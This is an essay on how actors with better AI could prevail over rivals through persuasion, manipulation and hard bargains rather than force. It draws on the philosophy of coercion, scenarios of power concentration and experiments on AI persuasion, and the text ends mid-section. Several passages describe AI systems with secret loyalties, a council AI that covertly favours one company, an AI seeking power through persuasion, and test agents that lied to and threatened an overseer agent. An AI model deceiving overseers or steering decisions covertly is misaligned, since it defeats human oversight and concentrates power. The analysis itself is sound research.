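# How actors with better AI could prevail over rivals without force

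## What counts as influence without force

A company, government or political group with better AI than its rivals might use it to gain power over them. Attacks, coups and threats are the familiar ways of doing so. Without using force, the actor could also turn public opinion against a rival, or strike bargains that the rival is free to refuse but that still leave it weaker. How far anyone could get by these means depends on technology and politics. It also depends on what separates a hard bargain from a threat, and winning over an audience from manipulating it. These distinctions are difficult to draw, and philosophers have argued over them since the late 1960s.

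An invented case shows both routes. Two states, Norland and Velia, compete for influence in the same region, and Norland has much better AI. For two years, Norland uses it to damage Velia's standing abroad, producing articles, briefings and replies to critics in dozens of languages. Most of the material is accurate, including reports that Velia defaulted on a port contract, but some is exaggerated and some is false. Two of Velia's neighbours let their trade agreements with it lapse. Norland then offers Velia ten years of AI services for its hospitals, tax offices and power grid at a low price, provided that Velia leaves a defence pact and stops contesting a sea border. Velia's ministers can find no comparable supplier, so they sign. No troops have moved and nobody has made a threat. Velia is better off than if it had refused the offer, but weaker against Norland than it was before the campaign.

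### Advantage, actors and aims

Norland has an AI advantage, meaning that it has more capable AI systems than its rival, has more of them, or can use them more freely. A rival is a competing company, political group or state whose power the advantaged actor wants to reduce or overtake. Power is roughly the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from the sociologist Max Weber.

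Stead and Hobbs describe several ways an actor could gain such an advantage. A country or laboratory can build a lead gradually, while a laboratory whose systems begin to improve themselves could pull ahead quickly. Someone could also seize existing systems by hacking, policy or force. Hardware is another source of advantage, and a few companies already dominate it. By their figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer could also gain an advantage without keeping its systems secret, because the structure of the market could let it sell them to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

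Actors with an AI advantage would want different things. An AI company might want a competitor's customers, or lighter rules from a government that relies on its services. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms and resist governance. A government might want votes in international bodies, access to ports or minerals, or the end of an unfriendly alliance. A political group inside a state, such as a party or a faction of a ruling coalition, might want to win over an opponent's voters or get the opponent to consent to a constitutional change. A bloc of states might want other countries to adopt its technical standards and leave a competing bloc.

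None of this requires a coup, which is an illegal and overt attempt by a small group to seize control of a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It examines the dangers of AI workforces loyal to one person, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, cyber offence, strategic planning and persuasion. An actor could use the same advantage in planning and persuasion for a lawful campaign or a coup. In the invented case, though, Norland's officials seize no office, and Velia's ministers and its neighbours' governments still make their own decisions.

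An AI advantage can also be much smaller than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Stead and Hobbs use the phrase more specifically for a lead in military and intelligence capabilities that would neutralise an adversary's deterrent and defences. Norland needed only a lead large enough to shift some opinions abroad and to have something Velia wanted.

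### Threats, offers and the baseline

A concession is something of value that a party gives up in an agreement it could have refused. Velia's departure from the defence pact is a concession only if Norland did not coerce Velia into it. Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be. Most of the philosophical difficulty is in deciding how well off they would otherwise be.

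Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant associated coercion with the power of states to force and punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, close study of the concept began only with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who looked instead at what one party, P, proposes to another, Q. In simplified form, P coerces Q if and only if:

- P wants to stop Q from taking some action;
- P tells Q, credibly, that P will respond to the action with a consequence that makes it less attractive to Q than holding back;
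- Q holds back, and does so partly to make that consequence less likely.

A threat that Q defies, or obeys for an unrelated reason, is therefore only attempted coercion. In *Coercion*, Kiener gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity.

An ordinary sale has almost the same structure as a robbery. The seller will deliver if and only if the buyer pays, and the robber will do harm if and only if the victim keeps her money. To tell them apart, Nozick compared the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Later philosophers made the comparison more precise by asking whether the outcome the recipient likes less, of complying or refusing, would leave her worse off than the baseline. The robber is making a threat, because a passerby who keeps her money normally comes to no harm. A travel agent selling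 a holiday is making an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay normally gets no holiday.

Philosophers call a proposal that combines a reward for compliance with a penalty for refusal a "throffer". Norland would make one if it promised Velia new medical AI for leaving the pact and said it would cut off Velia's existing satellite data if Velia stayed. This is a threat under the analysis just given, however large the reward, because refusing would leave Velia below the baseline.

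The stakes have to be high enough as well. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, expressed this as an inequality. Let D be the act that P demands, T the threatened consequence, and u the value that Q puts on an outcome. P coerces Q only if

u(D and not-T) − u(not-D and T) ≥ n,

where n is a threshold. A demand for money on pain of death clears it easily, and a demand for money on pain of having one's shoelaces tied together does not. Zimmerman admitted that he had no clear intuition about a robber who wants $199 and otherwise will throw ink on a $200 blazer, and he doubted that anyone could fix n precisely. By the same reasoning, a threat to switch off a translation service would hardly coerce a government, while a threat to switch off the software that runs its hospitals very well might.

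### Refusing to start and threatening to stop

Suppose Norland tells Velia, "Leave the pact or do without our AI." If Velia has never used Norland's systems, this is an offer, because Velia loses nothing it had by refusing. If Velia's hospitals have paid an annual fee to use those systems for six years, it is a threat, because they would otherwise expect a seventh year of service. The demand and the result of refusing are the same in both cases, but the baseline against which Velia's loss is measured is different.

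Nozick discussed a close parallel in which a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that the addict must now also perform some unpleasant task. He classed this as a threat to withhold the usual supply, but held that someone who had not been supplying the addict would be making an offer if he proposed a dose in return for the task. *Coercion* (2026), a set of university course notes on Nozick's essay, contains an objection to classing the regular supplier's demand as a threat. A shop that has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it steeply may be acting unfairly, but it has changed its terms without threatening anyone.

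Harry Frankfurt had made the same point against Nozick with the example of a butcher who raises his prices. He didn't consider this a threat unless the butcher was taking improper advantage of a customer in his power. Zimmerman agreed that a price rise is merely unattractive if the buyer can do better elsewhere. So how we judge Norland's cut-off depends heavily on whether Velia could find another supplier in time.

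The expected course of events is also a poor baseline when what is expected is itself wrong. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

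Under this rule, the cut-off is a threat even if Norland owes Velia nothing, because Velia prefers the continued service. If a state with life-saving medical AI has a duty to share it, then even refusing to begin supplying Velia unless Velia leaves the pact is a threat, because Velia would prefer that Norland do its duty. Nozick's example of a drowning man has the same feature. A passer-by who names a price for a rescue is making an offer if people normally let strangers drown, and a threat if they normally save them.

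Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion remains the usual starting point for later work, used only the moral baseline. In his account, P threatens Q by proposing to leave Q worse off than Q ought to be, which often means violating Q's rights, and the threat coerces if Q has no reasonable choice except to give in. Much would then depend on the contract. Norland would be threatening a breach if it had promised ten years of service and threatened to stop after six, but it would not violate Velia's rights by declining to renew an annual agreement.

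Zimmerman thought this was backwards. He argued that people object to coercion because it takes away freedom, and that a definition that requires settling everyone's rights first obscures this. He cited Daniel Lyons's case of a donor who has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no obligation to give and the demand may be just, yet the threat still looks coercive. Norland's cut-off closely resembles the donor's, which is a good reason to call it a threat whether or not any contract forbids it.

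Between states, the expected course of events is probably the more workable standard, because governments that disagree about what they owe one another can usually agree on which services were running last year. But a supplier can partly shape what its customers expect. If Norland sells only short contracts and says from the start that access depends on good relations, a later withdrawal is part of the expected course of events, and a threat to withdraw access is harder to distinguish from the ordinary operation of the agreement.

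### Offers that exploit or dominate

Even a genuine offer can be objectionable. Each side in a negotiation has an outside option, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The surplus is the value an agreement creates beyond the two outside options combined. A much stronger side can sometimes keep nearly all of the surplus. Philosophers usually call this exploitation, and they disagree about whether it can amount to coercion when the weaker side accepts willingly.

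Zimmerman argued that it matters how the weaker side became weak. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and the next day offers him a bad job at his factory there. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes an equally bad offer. Both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper is actively preventing him from having something better. Zimmerman was less certain about markets, but he was inclined to say that a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price coerces the sick, while a trader who happens to own the last stock after an accident merely exploits them.

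If Norland's AI is simply better than anyone else's, Norland is like the lucky trader. If it has used export controls or bulk purchases of chips to keep Velia from obtaining AI elsewhere, it is more like the trader who cornered the market. Zimmerman suspected that intention also matters. He compared two prosecutors who bring a heavy charge and later propose a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the charge, while the other brings it only to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thought only the second was coercing the defendant. A state that restricts chip exports for security reasons, and later finds the restriction useful in talks, would differ in the same way from a state that imposed it as leverage. Outsiders might struggle to tell the two apart.

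The disagreement may be partly verbal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests. One can say that the coercion lies in the earlier act of blocking better options, and that the offer only takes advantage of it. Either way, Norland's publicity campaign matters to how we judge its bargain, because it lost Velia two trade agreements and so worsened Velia's outside option before the talks began. If false stories did the damage, Norland helped create the weakness that its offer exploits. The charge of coercion is much harder to sustain if accurate reports did it, because Velia's neighbours then made an informed choice.

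Joan McGregor rejected the use of causes and baselines to define coercion. In her view, a strong party coerces a weak one when the weak party has nowhere else to go, and the strong party can influence whether it suffers a serious harm, such as loss of life, health or security, and takes advantage of this. Joel Feinberg gave more weight to the recipient's point of view. He held that an offer coerces if it leaves someone no choice except to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment only if she has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness or the poverty. But because Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure a person feels, his account implies that an extremely tempting offer can coerce too. Norland could then avoid coercing Velia by being less generous, which would be a strange conclusion.

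Other writers say the harm lies in being subject to someone else's will. Michael Garnett argued that such subjection is bad for a person even where nobody has acted wrongly. For a country that buys its AI from a rival, this concern applies mainly after it signs. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency as one way concentrated power becomes entrenched, either because a society can no longer function without advanced AI or because the alternatives have disappeared. Velia may accept Norland's offer freely, but accepting it sets a new baseline. Once Velia's hospitals depend on the service, any condition on renewal could be a threat, and its ministers may start avoiding disputes with Norland before anyone there asks them to.

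### Persuasion, manipulation and consent

Norland's campaign abroad raises a different problem, which is how to tell persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion means changing what people believe or want by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, as the report on Velia's default does. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, without a threat, as the invented stories do. Some tactics fall between the two. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists charm, exaggeration, inducing guilt, and stirring up an emotion that makes a choice seem more fitting than it is. People may turn to these tactics when reasons have failed and they are unwilling to use coercion.

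Manipulation is one way an actor could prevail without force. Persuasion and trade are acceptable largely because the other party can see what is being offered and decline it, but a deceived audience has had no such opportunity. Todd (2013) observes in *Manipulation* that manipulation seems morally troubling in ways that rational persuasion does not, and this lack of consent partly explains why.

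The exact point at which manipulation begins is unsettled. Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer intends to do to the other person's attitudes, which Werner (2024) calls an influencer-centred account in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. If intention is decisive, an official who believes a false story about Velia may not be manipulating anyone by repeating it, but a colleague who repeats it knowing it is false is. It is less clear whether a story counts as manipulation if an AI system wrote it at an official's general request and no person checked it.

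When Norland persuades foreign officials and citizens, Velia loses without having agreed to anything. In itself this is ordinary competition, like a party losing voters or a firm losing customers. But John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, put "the moral coercion of public opinion" beside legal penalties, and thought that for anyone who depends on other people's goodwill, opinion could be as effective as law. Most philosophers now use "coercion" more narrowly and exclude social pressure and emotional manipulation. In this sense, Norland does not coerce Velia by campaigning against it. It would coerce Velia if it threatened Velia's ministers with the campaign unless they left the pact, and they left because of that threat.

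Researchers have recently drawn similar distinctions for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and increasingly deal with one another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, without lies or threats. Deception introduces false premises. Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing penalties. The researchers point out that an AI agent can be coerced even if it cannot suffer, because it depends on tools, on finishing its task and on its performance scores.

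Smith and colleagues have no separate category for manipulation that avoids falsehood. They list manipulation as one technique of persuasion, alongside appeals to authority and to liking. A truthful message that works by making its reader feel guilty would therefore count as persuasion in their scheme, but as manipulation in the philosophical literature. Their definition of coercion also contains no explicit baseline, so it does not settle whether withdrawing a customary benefit imposes a cost.

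The categories overlapped in the researchers' tests. In three of the settings, one agent sought an overseer agent's approval for something the overseer had grounds to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. Agents told to persuade but not to fabricate still made false claims in 57% of these conversations, compared with 3.5% when they had no instruction to influence the overseer. Coercion was harder to identify. Overseers sometimes gave approval after a threat, but none of the 71 sentences in their approval messages that mentioned the threats or their consequences gave them as a reason. By Nozick's conditions, many of those approvals might not be coerced at all, since the threatened party has to comply partly to avoid the threatened consequence. Smith and colleagues also consider a reading familiar from studies of conflict between states, in which the arguments that accompany a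 threat let the target give way without appearing to back down. Velia's ministers would have the same motive to describe a forced concession as a sensible agreement, so their account of why they signed would be weak evidence that they had signed freely.

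## Three views of what an AI lead could win without force

In the invented case, Norland made Velia lose two trade agreements and bargained it into giving up a defence pact. Writers on AI and power disagree about how much further an actor with a bigger lead could go. Some think it could prevail over its rivals completely. Others expect the rivals to copy its technology, answer its campaigns and join forces against it. A third group sees little wrong with most of this influence, because the other side chose to trade or was free to reject the arguments, and thinks AI might even strengthen weaker actors.

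Researchers do not always stick to one of these views. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have argued at length that a lead could be enough, but they have also given some of the best reasons to doubt it.

### A lead could be enough

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Hadshar described how companies and governments with powerful AI might compete. She wasn't mainly imagining robot armies. She expected them to try "poisoning public opinion against your opponents" and to make deals in which other actors get something they want and, in return, let the leader carry on with its plans. Norland used both methods on Velia. Her argument is strongest in combination with Davidson's and with an essay from the online forum LessWrong:

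1. AI will eventually do most or all of the work that people do now, and whoever controls it can add workers by buying more computing power.
2. A few organisations will have much better AI than everyone else, partly because AI that helps to build better AI speeds up whoever is ahead.
3. Such an organisation can turn the public against its opponents and offer deals that others want to accept. It needs to be only slightly more persuasive than the most gifted people, some of whom have won control of whole countries.
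4. It can use the wealth and influence it gains to win more of both, until its rivals are too small to matter.
5. The people who stand to lose will have little to bargain with once nobody needs their labour, and they may not understand what is happening in time to resist.
6. The leader could therefore end up making the decisions that matter without a coup, an attack or a threat.

Hadshar compares an organisation with a large AI workforce to a company that suddenly grows ten or a hundred times bigger while its competitors stay the same size. Such an organisation can study problems more deeply and plan better than its rivals, and it needs far fewer people's consent. *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Workers can walk out, but if AI did the work, the leaders of a project on that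 scale would have to convince hardly anyone that it was a good idea, and strikes would lose their force.

Hadshar thinks power could become concentrated through deliberate seizures, through economic forces, or through damage to people's ability to understand events and act together, which she calls epistemic interference. Any one of these might be enough, but she worries most about combinations. For example, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is slower to object. She gives the gradual routes more weight relative to coups than Davidson does, though he also takes them seriously.

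Her illustration is an invented American company, Apex AI, whose systems become as good as human scientists at AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of losing to China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse, and citizens' own AI advisers tell them that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails. By 2035, executives at the two companies could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision in their favour. Nobody in the story makes a threat, but the outcome depends on manipulation, because the council's AI secretly favours Apex in ways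 that less advanced systems cannot detect.

Elections could continue throughout. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, doubted that people who had campaigned for decades to win the vote would give it up. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep it. In her scenario, party insiders would choose candidates with the help of AI that favours the technology companies, and voters without jobs would back whoever promised the most generous state support. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment out of public view.

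She supports this with a comparison to oil states. A government funded by oil gains much less from keeping its citizens healthy and productive than one funded by taxes on their work. By her rough figures, oil provides about 90% of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea and 70% in the Gulf states, none of which is very democratic, but only 30% in Norway. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived, in which case other established democracies might survive automation too. Or 30% may be too little to undermine democracy, in which case democracies would be in more danger if nearly all their revenue eventually came from AI. These few figures aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

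Hadshar doesn't claim that today's AI could produce such an outcome. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the range history has already seen. She also thinks that epistemic interference would probably not be enough by itself, and that people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

Davidson draws a bolder conclusion about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He argues that the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing faster than everyone else until it produced over 99% of the world's output. It would not have to act aggressively or break any international norms. AI workers would create wealth that buys more AI workers, so a large economy would keep pulling away from smaller ones. The two main conditions are that the country, or a bloc it belongs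 to, must first reach more than half of world output, and that it must make a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He finds it less likely, but still "strikingly plausible", that a single company could do the same.

This route could still involve coercion if the country used the technology it withheld as leverage, as Norland would by threatening to cut off Velia's hospitals. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop one country from pulling ahead.

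The LessWrong essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a much smaller lead would be enough. An AI would not need "super-persuasion", the ability to persuade people far better than any human can, to take power. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of countries with human abilities, so a somewhat more able AI could help a human ally do the same. It could support several promising candidates and concentrate on those who made progress. If such men succeeded because of a crisis, an AI could wait for one too, and the spread of AI might cause it.

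But all three men had armed supporters. Napoleon came to power in a military coup and Lenin in an armed uprising, and Hitler, though he became chancellor lawfully, had a party militia. Their careers show what persuasion can do when combined with force. The essay is also about an AI that wants power for itself, whereas a party or government with better AI would need a system willing to persuade people on its behalf. There is also an evolutionary reason to expect slow progress in persuasion. People have always tried to persuade each other and to avoid being fooled, so there may be less room for improvement than in mathematics, which our ancestors had little need for.

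A less dramatic version of the argument doesn't involve dictators. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that contests now decided by reasoning and rhetorical skill could "hinge on access to the most powerful AI systems". A campaign or lobbying firm with the best AI could then defeat a rival with a better case. In a close election, a small edge in persuasion might be enough. However, their experiments compared AI with people, whereas Norland's advantage is that its AI is better than Velia's. If both sides use AI, the gap in persuasiveness between them could be far smaller than the gap between AI and a human expert.

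### Rivals would keep up

The friend in the LessWrong essay held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, obvious bargains disappear because somebody buys them. In the same way, an easy method of gaining power shouldn't stay easy for long, because other people will adopt it or find a way to block it. The friend contrasted societies with software. A computer can be working normally one minute and be under a hacker's control the next, but people notice strange events, adapt and push back. With the work of several researchers added, the argument runs as follows:

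1. Changing someone's mind in a conversation is the easy part of influencing them. Getting their attention is harder.
2. Rivals answer a campaign with campaigns of their own, and audiences learn to distrust methods they have seen before.
3. Rivals can copy a leader's technology for much less effort than the leader spent on developing it.
4. Almost everyone else would lose if one actor became dominant, and together they are usually bigger than the leader.
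5. An AI lead will therefore bring gains that are limited and mostly temporary.

Felix Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts the experimental evidence that AI can persuade in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim, because it first needs people's attention and because existing views are hard to change. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

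Others have reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that AI was most persuasive in long conversations packed with information, but said it was unclear whether people would choose to have them outside an experiment. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, which covers experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, adds that the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with political chatbots greatly limits their impact for now.

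The attention problem is less serious for an actor that people already consult, such as a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Qureshi asked why people would believe what an AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people could have dismissed everything on the internet too, but instead they developed habits for deciding what to trust. She thinks events may eventually move so fast that nobody can follow them without AI. She worries more about mild bias in these systems than outrageous bias, because outrageous bias might lead people to abandon them, which would protect everyone.

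Some campaigns don't need a mass audience. Hadshar thinks journalists and judges may be more important checks on power than the general public. She also describes a lobbying effort in which AI tailors its approach to each member of Congress, and whoever runs it offers money and help with re-election. Officials who want that help will make time to listen. Simon's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Norland could turn a foreign public against Velia, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI company could win over a few dozen legislators.

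Rivals can also respond with AI of their own. Velia could use its older systems to correct false stories and present its side of the port dispute in the same dozens of languages. Those systems needn't be as good as Norland's if audiences mainly want to hear from both sides. This defence would fail if Norland could produce new claims faster than Velia could check them, or reach people Velia couldn't.

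Davidson himself raises the argument about copying, and he finds it the most convincing objection to his conclusion. In the twentieth century, China and Japan grew faster than the leading economies by adopting existing technology. More recently, in his account, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer each question, made similar systems easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI can train their own models on its answers, and they can take apart any chip or robot they buy.

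Norland gains influence over Velia by selling it AI, but each sale also gives Velia's engineers something to learn from. If Norland keeps its best systems at home, Velia learns less but also depends on Norland less. Norland's government would also have to stop its own companies from exporting those systems and accept somewhat slower growth. Davidson isn't sure how difficult this would be, or how much effort a leading country would make.

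A coalition can outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single country can, because it starts with a larger share of output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, as the Forethought essay points out. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, and every country had the same AI, the others could trade among themselves as a bloc three times its size. Davidson considers whether the members of a winning bloc would trust each other. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of the economy and 51 of them band together to outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson doubts this would always stop a bloc, because a shared ideology could keep its members together, and a single national government could prevent its own economy from splitting up.

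The leader can have allies too. Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips so that authoritarian countries fall behind. A leader could also prevent an opposing coalition by offering its potential members separate deals, which is close to what Hadshar meant by giving others what they want in exchange for letting the leader proceed. Velia's neighbours might together be strong enough to resist Norland, but each would be tempted to accept cheap AI and let the others resist.

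All of these responses could come too late. Hadshar observes that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. Rivals can take years to copy a chip or negotiate an alliance, and by then the leader may have used its advantage to secure something permanent, such as a constitutional change.

### Much of this influence is legitimate or spreads power

So far, an AI lead has looked like a danger that rivals may or may not be able to contain. It looks different if we start with what the other side gets from it. Liberal theorists of trade, defenders of open argument and people who hope AI will strengthen the weak each contribute part of a more favourable case:

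1. A country that freely accepts a trade expects to be better off than it would be without one, even if its partner is more advanced in every way.
2. Trade makes the stronger side dependent too, which gives it a reason to keep its partners content.
3. Nobody wrongs an audience by giving it reasons that it can inspect and reject.
4. AI makes persuasion and organisation cheap, which matters most to people who could not previously afford them.
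5. Much of the influence that better AI brings is therefore legitimate, and some of it will take power away from those who have most of it now.

The economist David Ricardo made the classic argument about trade in 1817. He supposed that Portugal needed the labour of 80 people for a year to make a certain amount of wine and 90 to make a certain amount of cloth, while England needed 120 for the same wine and 100 for the same cloth. Portugal is better at making both. But if it trades its wine for English cloth, it uses the labour of 80 people to get cloth that would have taken 90 to make at home. England uses the labour of 100 to get wine that would have taken 120. By the same reasoning, Norland could be better than Velia at everything and still make Velia richer by trading with it.

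Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that trade tends to produce peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry found that after major wars, the strongest states had sometimes accepted limits on their own power through shared institutions, because this reassured weaker states and made them willing to cooperate. A country with much better AI might likewise benefit from promising its customers secure access and a say in the rules.

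Those who fear an AI lead can fully accept Ricardo's argument that both countries can gain from trade, because it doesn't settle which country keeps most of the surplus or how their power over each other changes. After Velia signs, its hospitals and tax offices may work better every year even as it loses every dispute with Norland. The mutual dependence Montesquieu described is also weaker if Norland could easily find another customer but Velia could not find another supplier.

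The case for persuasion has a similar limit. Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation is much like the difference between Norland's accurate reports and its invented ones. He mentions uses of persuasion that most people would welcome, such as drawing people away from harmful conspiracy theories or helping them stop smoking. If a party uses better AI to find and explain real faults in its opponent's record, voters are better informed. But a campaign may not stay honest when dishonesty works. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the techniques that made AI more persuasive in its research also made it less accurate.

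The hope that AI will spread power depends mainly on cost. Simon writes that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. A charity with three employees can't pay for a team of canvassers, but it might be able to run thousands of conversations with possible donors. Activists opposing a mine could answer the company's technical claims without hiring a consultant. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Save the Children is large, but a small charity would gain more from not needing a fundraising firm.

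Lower costs don't automatically narrow the gap between rich and poor campaigns. Suppose it costs £100 to persuade one person, and that the activists have £5,000 and the mining company £500,000. The activists can persuade 50 people and the company 5,000. If AI halves the cost for both, they can persuade 100 and 10,000, so the company still persuades a hundred times as many. The activists would catch up somewhat if the company ran out of people to persuade, or if high costs had kept the activists from campaigning at all. If attention is the main constraint, as Simon believes, the advantage may go to whoever can buy the most advertising.

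Much also depends on whether everyone gets the same AI. Hadshar says she might not worry about concentrated power if AI made everyone much more capable, but she expects the rich to have better systems and more computing power, and notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. But her *Extreme power concentration* also describes how competition between companies could give consumers steadily better models, more companies could reach the frontier, and AI could make direct democracy easier by helping to combine many people's preferences. Tools that help large numbers of people coordinate might leave the majority "much more powerful than it has been in the past", she told Qureshi, though the same tools could help people plot a coup.

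### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much it matters that Velia has become weaker if it has also become richer. Most of the rest is about questions that evidence could help answer.

The claim that a lead in AI is enough depends on AI persuasion working on people who already have an opinion and hear from both sides, or at least on the officials and close-contest voters among them. If competing campaigns mostly cancel out, Norland's articles will do Velia little harm. The small charity would also have less reason for hope, because its opponents would have AI too.

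It is also uncertain whether better AI wins better terms in a negotiation. Norland succeeded largely because it had something Velia couldn't get elsewhere, and an ordinary negotiator might have done just as well. AI might help by preparing more thoroughly or judging more accurately what the other side will accept. If it helps little in these ways, a lead in AI improves the leader's bargaining position only through what it gives the leader to sell.

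How much the leader can charge depends on how long its rivals keep their alternatives. If Velia can buy slightly worse AI from another country, or build its own two years later, it can refuse a bad offer, and the liberal account of trade fits well. If it has no other supplier and no prospect of one, Hadshar's and Davidson's fears become much more realistic.

Rivals and citizens can resist only if somebody notices what is happening. Tanks in a capital are hard to miss, but journalists and regulators might overlook a slight bias in the advice given to officials, or a series of private contracts that each seem reasonable. Hadshar's argument depends on people noticing too late, whereas those who expect societies to push back assume that people will notice while they still have the means to resist.

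People on every side appeal to history, whether to dictators, oil states or the rapid growth of Japan and China. The most useful cases would be ones where someone with a clear advantage in information or wealth gained power over rivals who were free to refuse. Even if such advantages had rarely brought power, that wouldn't settle the matter, because no earlier technology could replace most human labour, and Hadshar is predicting something "way more extreme than anything we've seen in the past". But if the future differs that much from the past, Norway and the Gulf offer less support for her view.

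## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Whether an AI lead could turn the public against a rival depends first on whether AI can change minds. Researchers usually test this by asking paid participants how far they agree with a statement, having them read a message or chat with a persuader, and then asking again. A control group chats about something unrelated or sees no persuasive material. The percentage-point effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If people who discussed assisted dying with an AI end up at 61 on average and the control group ends up at 50, the effect is 11 points. Most of the people who talked to the AI may only have become less sure of their original view, so this doesn't mean that 11% of them changed sides.

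### From parity to a lead

For several years, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), drew this conclusion from 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI played roles such as virtual assistant, journalist or doctor. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), reached a similar result for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and combined seven, with a total of 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and humans.

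The seven studies measured persuasion on different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted every result to a common one:

g = J × (M_AI − M_human) / s

Here M is a group's average result, s is the standard deviation (how widely individual results vary), and J is a correction for small samples. A value of 0 means AI and humans did equally well. The combined estimate was 0.02, too close to zero to count as a difference.

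This average covered very different tests. Five of the 12 comparisons used the early models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and seven gave people a single message to read instead of a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues couldn't show that the model, the format or the topic mattered on its own. Together these factors explained 82% of the differences between studies, but with only 12 comparisons, such a good fit could easily be luck.

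Larger experiments suggest that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. People who read a 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and people who talked with it moved by 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear benefit from interaction or from tailoring a message to its reader. But a three-point gap is hard to detect without many participants, so the larger study probably deserves more weight.

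### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In the first three experiments, each participant gave an opinion on one of ten questions about British policy, such as whether to keep the monarchy or whether to raise the pension age. The participant then exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing which it was. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

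The researchers went to some trouble to find and motivate good human opponents:

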